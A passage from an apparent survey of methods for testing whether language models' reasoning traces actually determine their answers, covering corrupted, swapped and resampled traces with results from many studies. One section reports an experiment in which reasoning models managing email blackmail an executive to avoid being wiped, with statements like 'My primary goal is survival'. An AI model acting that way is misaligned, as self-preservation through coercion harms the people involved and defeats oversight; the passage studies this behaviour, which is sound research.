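Compared with training on solutions alone, swapped traces added nothing and did clear harm on the cave-like mazes, while correct traces raised accuracy on mazes with long corridors by 21 points. Swapped traces look very effective compared with the untrained model, but this experiment does not support the idea that irrelevant traces are nearly as good as relevant ones.

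Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, repeated the test on iGSM, a set of artificial school mathematics problems. All arithmetic in iGSM is modulo 23, meaning that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, and a program can check each step of a trace. They trained models of 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations and tested them on problems with up to 23:

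| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| Swapped, same number of operations | 81.4% | 19.2% | 16.1% | 17.1% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% of sentences shuffled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |

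The model scores 82% with swapped traces, despite never writing a relevant trace, partly because many of the problems are short. Nearly half of the problems in that column need at most four operations, and the model solves almost all of those. It solves 30% of problems with 11 operations and only 16% to 20% of those with 15 or more. A model that always answered zero would score about 15%, because multiplying by zero anywhere in a calculation tends to make the final answer zero.

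The model trained without traces did better than the one trained on swapped traces in every column, although the gap on the hardest problems is negligible. The 82% therefore reflects how many of the problems a model can solve without any trace, not a benefit from irrelevant traces. Matching the swapped traces on the number of operations made almost no difference, so a mismatch in difficulty doesn't explain the poor results.

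Puduppully and colleagues suggest that swapped traces did so much better in mazes because the unfamiliar mazes had a different structure but the same grid size, while the harder iGSM problems need longer chains of calculation. Like filler, an irrelevant trace can't store the result of one step for use in the next.

The shuffled traces in the table are much less corrupt than they may sound. For the 10% condition, Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the tokens in the first tenth of each trace's sentences, or 21% of the tokens after rounding to whole sentences. Accuracy hardly changed. The small gain at 23 operations means little, since two runs with correct traces differed by about ten points there. None of the model's traces passed the program's check, but one unreadable sentence is enough to fail a trace, even if the rest could still be a sound calculation.

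The position of the damage probably also matters. The first sentence of an iGSM trace can use only information from the problem, because no earlier results exist, so a model can recover its content from the question. Scrambling 30% of the sentences also destroys results that later steps need, and accuracy at 20 operations fell from 83% to 44%. That was still far above the 18% without a trace, so even partly unreadable traces helped the model considerably.

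## Corrupting steps while keeping the surface of the trace

Scrambling sentences or swapping in a trace from another question changes many things at once. A much smaller edit changes a single value, so that the first line of the trace about the pens reads "12 x 3 = 37". This makes the line false but keeps the length, syntax, layout and nearly all of the text the same.

Changing 36 to 37 after "12 x 3 =" changes more than the meaning of the step. The model gives 37 a very low probability there, and such an unlikely token might affect the model's later output whatever the number is. The researcher therefore also needs to test a paraphrase that changes the wording but keeps the meaning.

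### Meaning and wording in a 2 × 2 design

Crossing the two edits gives four versions of the line:

| | Original wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 12 x 3 = 36 | 12 pens at 3 dollars bring in 36 |
| False value | 12 x 3 = 37 | 12 pens at 3 dollars bring in 37 |

For each version, the researcher records how often the answer differs from the original one. The version with the true value and the original wording is just a rerun, so its flip rate is the noise floor. Here are invented flip rates for two models:

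| Version | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True value, original wording | 4% | 4% |
| True value, new wording | 6% | 38% |
| False value, original wording | 40% | 40% |
| False value, new wording | 43% | 44% |

For model A, the false value adds 36.5 points on average and the new wording adds 2.5, as expected if the model depends on the meaning of the line. For model B, the false value adds 36 points in the original wording but only 6 in the new wording, because almost any edit disrupts the model. A researcher who tried only the false value in the original wording would see 40% for both models and might conclude that they depend equally on the line's meaning.

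The paraphrase changes more of the text than the false value does but has a smaller effect on model A, which makes the result for model A more convincing. A lighter rewording might not have affected model B, so the researcher should try paraphrases of several strengths before attributing the effect to wording in general.

Another version of the corruption can distinguish a model that uses the value in a step from one that only reacts to bad arithmetic. Changing the line to "12 x 4 = 48" keeps the arithmetic correct but contradicts the price in the question. The first model will carry the 48 forward and answer 210, while the second will still answer 150.

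### The rest of the trace

After the edit to 37, the next line still begins with 36, and how the researcher handles this mismatch changes what the test measures. If the researcher leaves the rest of the trace unchanged, the model can pick up the correct value from the next line. Carrying the error through to "The answer is 155" brings back the problem of copying. Cutting the trace off after the false line avoids both problems but also removes every later step.

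In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) corrupted one step at a time in traces for word problems, logic problems and bracket matching, with edits like changing "15 × 2 = 30" to "15 × 2 = 32". To keep the surface nearly fixed, they allowed a difference of at most two tokens and limited the rise in perplexity, a measure of how poorly the model predicts a text, to a factor of 1.5 on the word problems and 3.5 on the other tasks.

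Their score is normalized logit difference decay, or NLDD. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. If m is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, then

NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|.

A margin that falls from 8 to 2 gives an NLDD of 75, and one that falls from 8 to −2 gives 125. Dividing by the clean margin puts different models on one scale. Ye and colleagues present an earlier step as the one that makes models comparable, in which they divide each margin by a constant that describes the typical spread of the model's logits. But this constant cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

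When an answer has several tokens, the score uses only the first, so it can't distinguish 150 from 155 in a model that tokenizes each digit separately.

On the word problems, the average was about 97 for a Llama model, 96 for a DeepSeek model and 61 for a Gemma model. On the logic problems, it was 21, 84 and −52. Gemma got 99% of the logic problems right, and Ye and colleagues conclude that its trace was a rationalization after the fact. But changing the trace moved the margin by half its size, so a score of −52 doesn't show that the trace was irrelevant. The change also removed all later steps, and they acknowledge that their design mixes the two effects. A clean trace cut at the same place would separate them. Ye and colleagues also made paraphrases as controls but report no results for them.

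### The answer line

Researchers often corrupt different parts of a trace to find out which part matters most. Garcia showed that this can measure something much simpler. He divided traces into thirds and corrupted every step he could in one third, by swapping operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". These are the accuracies for Qwen 2.5 with 3 billion parameters on GSM8K:

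| Traces | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third | Last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without the answer line | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

When the trace includes the answer line, only the last third appears to matter. Removing the answer line shrinks the effect of corrupting the last third from −0.760 to −0.040, and the middle third then has the largest effect. Garcia reports a sample of 300 questions for this comparison, but his detailed tables attribute the −0.760 to a set of 100.

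Some of the shrinkage follows from the test's design. The trace about the pens has four lines, so its last third is little more than the answer line. Once that line is replaced, almost nothing is left there to corrupt. This supports Garcia's main point, that the original test was mostly a test of the answer line, but it also means that the −0.040 is weak evidence about whether the last calculations matter.

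Removing a line can disturb a model in other ways. Garcia replaced the answer line with a placeholder. One version, "Therefore. Let me verify this computation.", led the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to put a minus sign in front of 94 of 100 answers. A more neutral sentence avoided that, but accuracy on uncorrupted traces was still only 27%, compared with 61% when the answer line was there. With this placeholder, corrupting the last third of the trace raised accuracy by 12 points.

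He therefore also looked at the 76 questions, out of 300, that this model answered correctly both with and without the answer line. Corrupting the last third made 74 of these answers wrong when the trace had an answer line and 8 when it didn't. This result may not hold for the 121 other questions that the model answered correctly only with the line.

### Correct steps with a wrong answer line

Garcia also ran a 2 × 2 experiment of his own, crossing the steps with the answer line. The table gives the share of correct answers, first for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and then for Qwen3 with 8 billion:

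| | Correct answer line | Wrong answer line |
|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 100% / 100% | 40% / 35% |
| Corrupted steps | 95% / 99% | 2% / 5% |

He infers that the answer line dominates and that the quality of the steps matters far less, changing accuracy by 1 to 5 points. The effect of the steps is that small only when the answer line is correct. When it is wrong, correct steps raise accuracy by 38 points in the smaller model and 31 in the larger. The answer line has the bigger effect overall, but the models do use the steps, although this doesn't show when a correct answer line makes them unnecessary.

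The effect depends on where the false answer appears. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model followed a false answer 59% of the time when it was the last step of the trace, but only 2% of the time when it was in a header before the question. The effect also occurs when the model wrote the steps itself. When the 3-billion-parameter model read its own correct steps followed by a false answer line, it gave the false answer 69% of the time, about as often as with prewritten traces (63%). On 150 common-sense questions with answers in words, the rate was 76%.

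Garcia built 60 artificial problems with traces that have no answer line. Corrupting the first third of these traces cut the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, from 80% to 3%, while corrupting the middle or last third lowered it by 8 to 10 points. This doesn't show that the start of a trace matters most in general, because Garcia wrote these traces so that the first steps name the quantities from the question and everything later depends on those names. In the GSM8K traces without an answer line, corrupting the first third did less damage than corrupting either of the other thirds.

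He recommends three precautions for anyone who corrupts traces:

1. Run the question-only control, and go on only if the trace clearly raises accuracy.
2. Find out where the traces state the final answer, and report it.
3. Corrupt the beginning, middle and end separately, and report all the results.

If the traces do end in an answer line, he advises repeating the whole test without it. These precautions are easy to take and would have prevented the misreading of the −0.760. They don't include a paraphrase, so a researcher who takes them could still mistake sensitivity to any edit for sensitivity to meaning.

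### Larger models

In Garcia's results for correct steps followed by a false answer line, larger models are less likely to follow that line, but size is only part of the explanation. In the plain format, the final sentence names the wrong number. The other format uses a stronger ending.

| Model | Parameters | Format | Gave the false answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 3 billion | Stronger | 63% | 28% |
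| Qwen 2.5 | 7 billion | Stronger | 100% | 0% |
| Mistral | 7 billion | Stronger | 98% | 2% |
| Qwen3 | 14 billion | Stronger | 48% | 52% |
| Phi-4 | 14 billion | Plain | 30% | 39% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 14 billion | Plain | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 32 billion | Plain | 1% | 94% |

The 100% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model ignores minus signs, which the model often added for no reason. When only exact matches count, it gave the false answer 30% of the time and never gave the correct one. The fairest comparison across sizes is therefore Qwen 2.5 in the plain format, where the rate falls from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% and then 1% as the models get larger. At 14 billion parameters, the rate ranges from 6% to 48% depending on the model and the format.

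The 32-billion-parameter model followed the false line only once on the 70 questions it couldn't answer without a trace. Its ability to answer the other 30% without one is therefore not enough to explain why it rarely followed the false line.

Garcia also concludes that the position effect disappears at this size. He cites the 32-billion-parameter model's score, which fell by at most 2 points when any third of a trace without an answer line was corrupted. But the smallest model also lost little on such traces, so the same test with the answer line in place would be needed to settle the question.

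Other work on larger models is consistent with the weaker effect. In the shuffling experiments, models of 14 and 120 billion parameters performed almost as well when Wang and Wei deleted statements of the answer and Chen, Liao and colleagues inserted false ones into ordered traces. These experiments differed from Garcia's in task and type of edit as well as model size. Wang and Wei's model chose among listed options, and the long traces used by Chen, Liao and colleagues repeated the true answer alongside an implausible false one. Garcia replaced the only answer line in a short solution with a plausible wrong number, which was the last thing the model read before answering.

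Stripping answers can also sharply lower accuracy in larger models if steps that are enough to produce the answer are removed too. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) deleted every step that stated the answer or was enough on its own to produce it, then made the model complete a sentence that began "So the answer is". On HARP, a set of competition problems, a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had 3,014 correct traces that it needed in order to answer. After the deletions, only 1,022 of them (34%) still led to the right answer in at least four of five attempts. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, 2,430 of 3,578 did (68%).

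In the trace about the pens, this rule would probably delete "30 x 5 = 150" along with the answer line. Garcia's rule deletes only the answer line, which leaves 150 in the text. The model in the stricter test also couldn't redo the missing step before answering. Much of the disagreement over whether models need a stated answer may result from differences in how much the researchers deleted and how the model had to reply.

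### Redundancy

Garcia's 32-billion-parameter model also shows why a corrupted step may have no effect. It solved 30% of the problems from the question alone and all of them with traces that had no answer line. The trace therefore raised accuracy by 70 percentage points, yet which third of it he corrupted made almost no difference. The model could answer from the question and the other two thirds.

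The trace about the pens contains 36 twice. If the first 36 is changed to 37, the model can still read 36 on the next line or multiply 12 by 3 again. If only the second is changed, the model can still read the first. Either edit alone might leave the answer at 150, even if the model can't solve the problem without seeing a 36 somewhere. Corrupting one step measures what that step adds when all the others are present, so it can show no effect when the value is repeated elsewhere.

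An unchanged answer after a single edit is therefore weak evidence that the model didn't use the edited step. Researchers can strengthen the test by changing every copy of the value, or by removing steps together until the answer changes.

Nikankin and colleagues did the latter with five models of up to 20 billion parameters. They kept only questions that the model needed a trace for, removed the steps that gave the answer, as described, and cut each trace off at the first point where it was enough for the model to answer correctly. They then tried removing the remaining steps one at a time. They kept a removal only if the model still answered correctly in at least four of five attempts and did not assign too low a probability to the remaining text. The second condition rules out absurd traces, such as a bare statement of the answer to a hard problem.

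They ranked the steps by how strongly each one influenced later steps inside the model, then tried removing them, starting with the least influential. On average, 18% to 31% of the steps remained, depending on the model and the problem set. Removing steps in random order left only slightly more, 22% to 33%. This suggests that many different selections of steps are probably enough for the right answer, and that a step that can be removed from one selection may be essential in another.

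When another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided from the text which steps were important, 31% to 43% were left. So the model may not need a step that looks important to a reader. A researcher who corrupts the steps that seem central could easily underestimate how much the model depends on its trace.

Nikankin and colleagues considered replacing a step with a paraphrase, filler or an incorrect version instead of removing it. They rejected all three options by argument, without an experiment. They note that changing a single step often has no measurable effect, so a test has to change many steps at once. Each replacement also adds new text, which makes it hard to tell whether a changed answer comes from removing the old steps or adding the new ones.

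That is a good reason to prefer removal when the aim is to find a small sufficient set of steps, but a weaker one when the aim is to test for semantic dependence. Deleting "12 x 3 = 36" removes its tokens, format and place in the sequence along with its meaning. Filler of equal length would keep the number of tokens, a paraphrase would keep the meaning, and "12 x 3 = 37" would keep nearly everything except the meaning. Replacements add text, which makes them awkward for pruning but lets them serve as controls for one another.

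### Edits that imply one correct new answer

Flip rates count any change of answer, but a change is more informative if the researcher can predict the new answer. If the researcher changes only one number in the trace about the pens, to 37, and deletes everything after that line, a model that works from the edited line should answer 155. An unrelated number would suggest, as with donor traces, that the edit only disrupted the model.

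The tests by Somov and colleagues allow such predictions because they use a fixed rule, C, to turn an intermediate record, m, into a decision. In one of their four tasks, the model marks a list of statements about a student's chemistry answer as true or false, and the rule adds up the points for the true ones, so flipping a mark changes the score by a known amount. The other tasks use sub-questions about a factual claim, a query on a table, and the record of a program's variables described earlier.

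For each question, they checked whether the model's decision matched its own record, and whether it matched the edited record m* when they gave it that one instead. Their strict measure requires both:

F_strong = (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ = C(m) and ŷ* = C(m*)],

where ŷ and ŷ* are the decisions before and after the edit. Averaging the results for their 12 models gives:

| Task | Matched own record | Matched edited record | Matched both |
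|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 63% | 58% | 46% |
| Fact-checking | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Statements about tables | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Program output | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Somov and colleagues focus on the gap between how often a model's answers match the original record and how often they match both the original and corrupted records. This gap averages 17 to 24 points on every task except the one about tables. They take it as a sign that models don't really rely on the record, but a model that always relies on the record would also show a gap if it sometimes applied the rule incorrectly. For example, if it applied the rule correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors across attempts, it would match the original record 70% of the time and both records 49% of the time, a gap of 21 points.

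Comparing the original record directly with the edited one is fairer, and the loss is then only about 6 points in chemistry grading and about 15 in fact-checking and program output. On the statements about tables, the models matched the edited record more often than their own. The clearest evidence that models bypass the record comes from the program task, where the largest model's answers matched its own record 74% of the time and an edited one 17% of the time. The model apparently often worked out the output from the source code instead, which a strong model can do for a short program.

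The number of possible answers limits how much the prediction can add. Fact-checking and the table task each have only two verdicts, so any valid change of verdict matches the prediction, and the test is no better than a flip rate. Grading and program output have more possible answers, so a disrupted model would seldom produce the predicted value by chance.

Somov and colleagues either put an error into a correct record (a counterfactual edit) or replaced an incorrect record with the right one (a correction). Only a counterfactual edit makes the record conflict with the question. After a correction, the record and the question lead to the same answer, so a model could give that answer without using the record. Yet most models matched the record less often after corrections, possibly because corrections apply only to questions on which the model's own record was wrong, which are presumably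 harder.

A model might also ignore an edit because it takes the edit for a mistake. One experiment tested this by telling the models that someone might have altered the record and that they should treat it as "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH". For Qwen3 with 8 billion parameters, the share of questions on which the model matched both records rose from 52% to 63% in grading, fell from 31% to 21% in fact-checking and stayed the same on the other two tasks. Taking edits for mistakes therefore can't be the main reason this model ignores them. Training it to prefer answers that follow edited records gave a share of 73% in grading but only 29% in fact-checking.

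### Perturbations as a check on a judge

These tests all measure whether the answer depends on the trace. *FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) instead uses corrupted text to test whether each part of a trace follows from the part before it. A language model's own judgment of this can be unreliable, because language models tend to approve of their own writing and may mistake familiar wording for a logical connection.

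So Sun and colleagues have the model compare instead of rate. They split the trace after some step i and have a model write a different continuation from the same opening, with a planted error such as a wrong operation or a missing step. For the pens, the opening might be "12 x 3 = 36", the original continuation "36 - 6 = 30" and so on, and the perturbed one "36 + 6 = 42" and so on. The judge then picks the better continuation. With L steps and a set E of error types, the score is

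F = (1 / (|E|(L − 1))) Σᵢ Σₑ 1[the judge prefers the original to the version with error e].

Because a model wrote both continuations and they share an opening, a general bias toward the model's own style should affect both about equally and cancel out. A paired comparison with a surrogate trace relies on the same reasoning.

Sun and colleagues multiply F by the judge's confidence that the trace leads to the correct answer, and use the product to choose among several traces for the same question. With this method, GPT-4o-mini answered 86.6% of MATH-500 questions correctly, compared with 78.7% with an ordinary trace and 82.8% with a method that combines several sampled answers. On GSM8K, it answered 91.8% correctly, slightly less than the 92.4% with an ordinary trace. The product is useful for selection on MATH-500, but the gains could come from either factor, so they are not direct evidence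 that F measures dependence between steps.

F is also an imperfect measure of dependence, because a judge that notices planted errors will prefer the original even if its steps are barely connected. A high score may therefore show only that the errors were easy to spot. Sun and colleagues call the planted error an instrumental variable, a source of variation that affects the outcome only through the cause under study, but an error that the judge notices affects the outcome directly. A new continuation with no planted error would be a better null baseline, because it would show how often the judge prefers the original when nothing is wrong with the alternative.

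## Resampling the trace from the model itself

The model would probably not have written a false equation, a donor trace or a row of dots at the point where each appears. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) call an intervention on-policy if the model could plausibly have produced the new text after everything before it, and off-policy otherwise. Even accurate text can be off-policy, like the verbose rewrites whose first token the models always rejected.

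The model's response to an off-policy edit depends on both what the new text says and how out of place it seems. Out-of-place text may disrupt the model and change its answer regardless of what the text means. The model may also ignore or correct the text and keep its answer, even though reasoning it generated itself at that point would have changed the answer. A researcher could then wrongly report that the step has no influence.

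### How models treat text they did not write

Models process their own writing differently from other models' writing. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of five chat models' next-token predictions, which is low when a model is nearly sure of the next token and high when many tokens seem possible. Each model read replies to the same 20 prompts, some its own and some by the other four, and had its lowest entropy on its own text. The difference was close to zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

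Part of the effect comes from an internal signal of how unexpected the latest token was, so an unlikely 37 after "12 x 3 =" could make a model's next predictions less certain. But less certain predictions can still depend on the text so far.

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to reasoning inserted into their replies. They asked models to choose between pairs such as indie games and blockbuster games, and kept the questions on which a model's preference was stable. Then they started the model's reply with reasoning for the other option and let the model continue from mid-sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 moved back towards its own preference in 48.6% of cases. When asked whether someone else had written part of its reply, it said yes in about 35% of the cases where someone had, and never when nobody had.

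In a quarter of all cases, the model went back to its own preference without identifying the inserted text as foreign. A model that doesn't object to an edit may therefore still have rejected it. Unfamiliar style mainly affected whether models noticed the insertion, while disagreement with its content mainly affected whether they resisted it. On-policy wording alone would not remove all resistance, because some of it is a reaction to what the text says.

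### Recovery after an edit

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, took correct traces from nine open-weight reasoning models and cut each one at five different points. At each cut they made one of seven changes, then let the model continue. The changes included a correct step by another model, a paraphrase of the trace so far, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and a false mathematical fact. They sampled eight continuations of each edited trace, on 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic, for a total of nearly three million.

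On almost every problem, most models still got the right answer in at least five of the eight attempts. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least often. The share of sentences expressing doubt, normally 15%, rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted into its trace, one model wrote "Wait, hold on, that's about slavery and the Civil War" and returned to the problem.

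This kind of recovery can make a step look inert, as it probably did when Gemma redid its corrupted calculations. If a researcher changes the second line of the trace about the pens to "36 - 6 = 28" and the model continues with "Wait, 36 - 6 is 30", the answer stays at 150 even though it may depend entirely on the repaired trace. Checking the continuation for corrections and extra length would reveal the repair. For example, the Wikipedia paragraph made traces 54% longer in a 14-billion-parameter model.

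Paraphrasing lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change. It also reduced the share of sentences expressing doubt to about 8%. Von Recum and colleagues suggest that the rewriting removed hedges and the models then continued in the same confident style. A paraphrase is therefore not always a harmless control. But the paraphrasing rewrote everything up to the cut, while the other changes affected only one step, so the comparison also reflects how much text changed.

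The study measures added length against the original trace, so it doesn't separate the effect of an edit from the effect of restarting. After every kind of edit, including a correct step by another model, Phi-4-reasoning-plus produced traces at least four times as long as the originals. Restarting from the same point with no edit would show how much of this increase the edits caused. It would also give the right baseline for accuracy, because the original traces were all chosen for being correct, and a fresh continuation might fail even without an edit.

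Text by another model did not always cause trouble. When the researchers switched models after the edit, recovery depended far more on the ability of the model that finished the trace than on which model had started it. QwQ-32B recovered on 97% to 99% of problems, depending on the starting model, and the smallest model on 65% to 68%.

### Replacing a sentence by resampling

Macar and colleagues avoid foreign text by cutting the trace just before a sentence and letting the model regenerate everything from that point. They used a scenario in which a model manages a company's email, learns that an executive is about to have it wiped, and finds evidence that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, they collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence.

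The importance of a sentence Sᵢ is

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ].

Here p(A) is the distribution of outcomes when the sentence stays, and p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) is the distribution when the model has written a replacement Tᵢ with a different meaning. A separate model compares the meanings. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are:

D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / qₖ).

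If 80% of continuations with the sentence end in blackmail and 50% of those without it do, the sentence's importance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22.

This score has a noise floor because the divergence can't be negative. With 100 samples on each side and two outcomes, neither rare, sampling error alone produces an average score of about 0.01.

Resampling can give a very different result from a test on a finished trace. In another experiment, Qwen3-8B decided whether to invite job candidates to an interview. Traces containing "Therefore, the answer is no" led to a refusal 99% of the time, but writing that sentence hardly changed the probability of refusal, because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer. Garcia's models often followed a false answer line in a finished trace, so an answer line can strongly affect a model that reads it, even if generating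 the line has almost no effect.

### Content that comes back

When a researcher removes a step and resamples, the model may restore the step's content later in the trace. If the new step omits "12 x 3 = 36", for example, the model may still write "so daily sales are 36 dollars" two lines later. Resampling once would then make the calculation look unimportant, much as redundant steps hide the effect of a single corruption.

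Macar and colleagues therefore measure resilience, the number of rounds of resampling a sentence's content survives:

1. Resample from the sentence onwards.
2. Find the sentence in the new continuation that is closest in meaning to the original.
3. If it is close enough, add one to the count and resample from that sentence.
4. Stop when no close match appears, or after a fixed number of rounds.

They then recompute importance using only continuations in which the content never returns:

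importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for all j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ].

Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", disappeared after about one to four rounds. Their importance++ was only 0.001 to 0.003, which is equivalent to moving an evenly split decision by two to four percentage points. Sentences that set out a plan scored higher. The first importance measure had shown little difference between these categories.

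The high scores for plans are partly a result of how continuations are selected. A continuation that never mentions anything like threatening to expose the affair is unlikely to end in blackmail, so selecting such continuations also selects against blackmail. The low score for self-preservation is more informative, because a model can easily blackmail someone without writing about its own survival.

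### Four sources for an inserted sentence

To compare on-policy and off-policy text, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail or whistleblowing, for example by expressing doubt or raising ethical concerns. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from another model's traces or the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those with the intended meaning.

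Inserting off-policy sentences changed the final decision little, while some resampled sentences eliminated blackmail or whistleblowing. The next table shows how the model responded immediately after the insertion, including on mathematics problems. In the remaining cases, the model acknowledged the sentence but kept its plan.

| Source of sentence | Blackmail: no effect / new plan | Whistleblowing: no effect / new plan | Mathematics: no effect / new plan |
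|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% / 64.7% | 14.0% / 78.5% | 9.2% / 64.7% |
| Another model | 26.1% / 64.2% | 25.7% / 70.5% | 24.2% / 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% / 62.0% | 17.8% / 77.8% | 22.5% / 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% / 67.4% | 7.1% / 87.4% | 32.3% / 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, doubts that the model itself had written could change its decision. A researcher who inserted "But I'm not sure." at the same point and found the same blackmail rate might conclude from this false null result that doubt in a trace has no effect. In one example, the model went on to talk about processing emails after the inserted sentence.

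In their presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues (2026) attribute the weak effects to models ignoring or overwriting text that seems "not me" or "not relevant". The table only partly supports this. Off-policy sentences changed the immediate plan in 62% to 65% of blackmail cases, almost as often as resampled ones, so models ignoring the sentences immediately can't explain most of the difference in final decisions. The models may have returned to blackmail later in the trace.

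The advantage also depends on the task. In mathematics, the models ignored resampled sentences most often and handwritten ones least, even though the resampled sentences had the highest average score for local effect (3.84 out of 5, versus 3.49 for handwritten ones).

Off-policy text can strongly influence a model that has no chance to reconsider. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) took 396 pairs of decisions with different original actions, combined the prompt from one decision with part of the reasoning from the other, and had the model choose an action immediately. The model gave the action from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the prompt's original action. An off-policy edit can therefore still be informative when it has an effect, although the lack of one is only weak evidence that a step is inert.

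An experiment that inserts text into a trace needs a control for the insertion itself. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) compares traces containing an inserted hint with traces the models wrote without any insertion, using 50 questions and 100 samples per condition. Adding a condition that inserts a sentence without a hint would help separate the effect of the hint's content from the effect of interrupting the trace.

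### The conditional randomization test

New traces that the model generates for the same question also make a good null baseline. The theory comes from the conditional randomization test, which *Panning for Gold* (Candès et al., 2016) introduced. Suppose geneticists want to know whether a gene variant X is related to a disease Y after accounting for all the other variants, Z. They need to know the distribution of X given Z, but not how the disease depends on the genes. They simulate new values of X from that distribution, leave Y and Z unchanged, and compare the test statistic for the real X with the statistics for the simulated ones.

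Here, X is the reasoning trace, Y is the answer and Z is the question. Geneticists can only approximate the distribution of X given Z, but a researcher with a language model can sample from it by running the model again. *On the power of conditional independence testing under model-X* (Katsevich and Ramdas, 2020) proves that the most powerful test statistic against a given alternative is the probability of Y given X and Z. A language model computes this probability itself, so researchers don't have to estimate it as they usually would.

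The application to traces that follows is derived from these results and is not a published method. The closest precedent is *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing* (Burns, Thomason and Tansey, 2019), which replaces parts of a model's input with plausible alternatives from a second model and ranks the original output among the resulting outputs. The paper recommends plausible replacements because a model's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data can be misleading.

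The null hypothesis is that, given the question, the answer doesn't depend on which trace the model happened to write:

P(a | q, z) = P(a | q) for every trace z the model might write.

The test has four steps:

1. Draw a trace z₀ from P(z | q), then an answer a from P(a | q, z₀).
2. Draw K fresh traces z₁, …, z_K for the same question with the same settings.
3. Keep the answer a fixed and compute ℓₖ = log P(a | q, zₖ) for all K + 1 traces.
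4. Compute p = (1 + the number of fresh traces with ℓₖ ≥ ℓ₀) / (K + 1).

To see why this is valid, consider what the answer reveals about the trace that preceded it. By Bayes' rule,

P(z₀ | q, a) = P(z₀ | q) · P(a | q, z₀) / P(a | q).

Under the null hypothesis, the last two probabilities cancel, leaving P(z₀ | q). The original trace then has the same distribution as the fresh ones even given the answer, so all K + 1 traces are exchangeable.

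As in the earlier permutation tests, the exact null hypothesis is almost certainly false, but the p-value is useful because negligible differences rarely produce a significant result. Given the set of traces and the answer, the chance that a particular trace was the original is proportional to P(a | q, zₖ). If these probabilities differ by at most 1%, the chance that the highest-ranked trace is the original is at most 1.01/(K + 1), compared with 1/(K + 1) under the null. Pooling a very large number of questions could still make tiny differences significant.

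The fresh traces must come from the same process as the original, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit. If the researcher discards wrong or unfinished originals, they must filter the fresh traces the same way. *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders* (2018) shows that a small mismatch raises the false-rejection rate by at most the total variation distance between the distributions of original and fresh traces, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any event. A distance of 0.03 could raise a 5% rate to at most 8%. With several questions, the distance is between the joint distributions, so small mismatches can add up.

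### Three questions, twelve traces

In this invented example, the model answers three questions, and the researcher samples three new traces for each question. Each entry is the log-probability of the model's original answer.

| Question | Original trace | Fresh 1 | Fresh 2 | Fresh 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pens | −0.1 | −0.2 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Cinema | −0.2 | −2.5 | −2.8 | −0.1 |
| A third question | −0.3 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −2.6 |

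The model's answer to the pens question was 150. The second fresh trace makes 150 so unlikely because it subtracts the rent only once and ends in 174.

There are 4³ = 64 ways to pick one trace per question, and under the null hypothesis each is equally likely to be the original set. The original total is −0.6. One other selection has a higher total, −0.5, and another ties with the original, so the p-value is 3/64, or about 0.047. On average, the original trace makes the answer almost four times as probable as a fresh one does.

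This could be due entirely to the answer line. To check, the researcher can add the stated answer to the kept properties s(z) and discard fresh traces that end in a different answer. The remaining traces are draws from P(z | q, s(z)), and the null hypothesis becomes P(a | q, z) = P(a | q, s(z)). Suppose this removes the five fresh traces with log-probabilities of −2.0 or lower. That leaves 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 selections, and the p-value rises to 3/12 = 0.25. The original traces now make the answers only about 9% more probable on average, so nearly all of the apparent effect came from differences in the stated answer.

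### When every trace reaches the same answer

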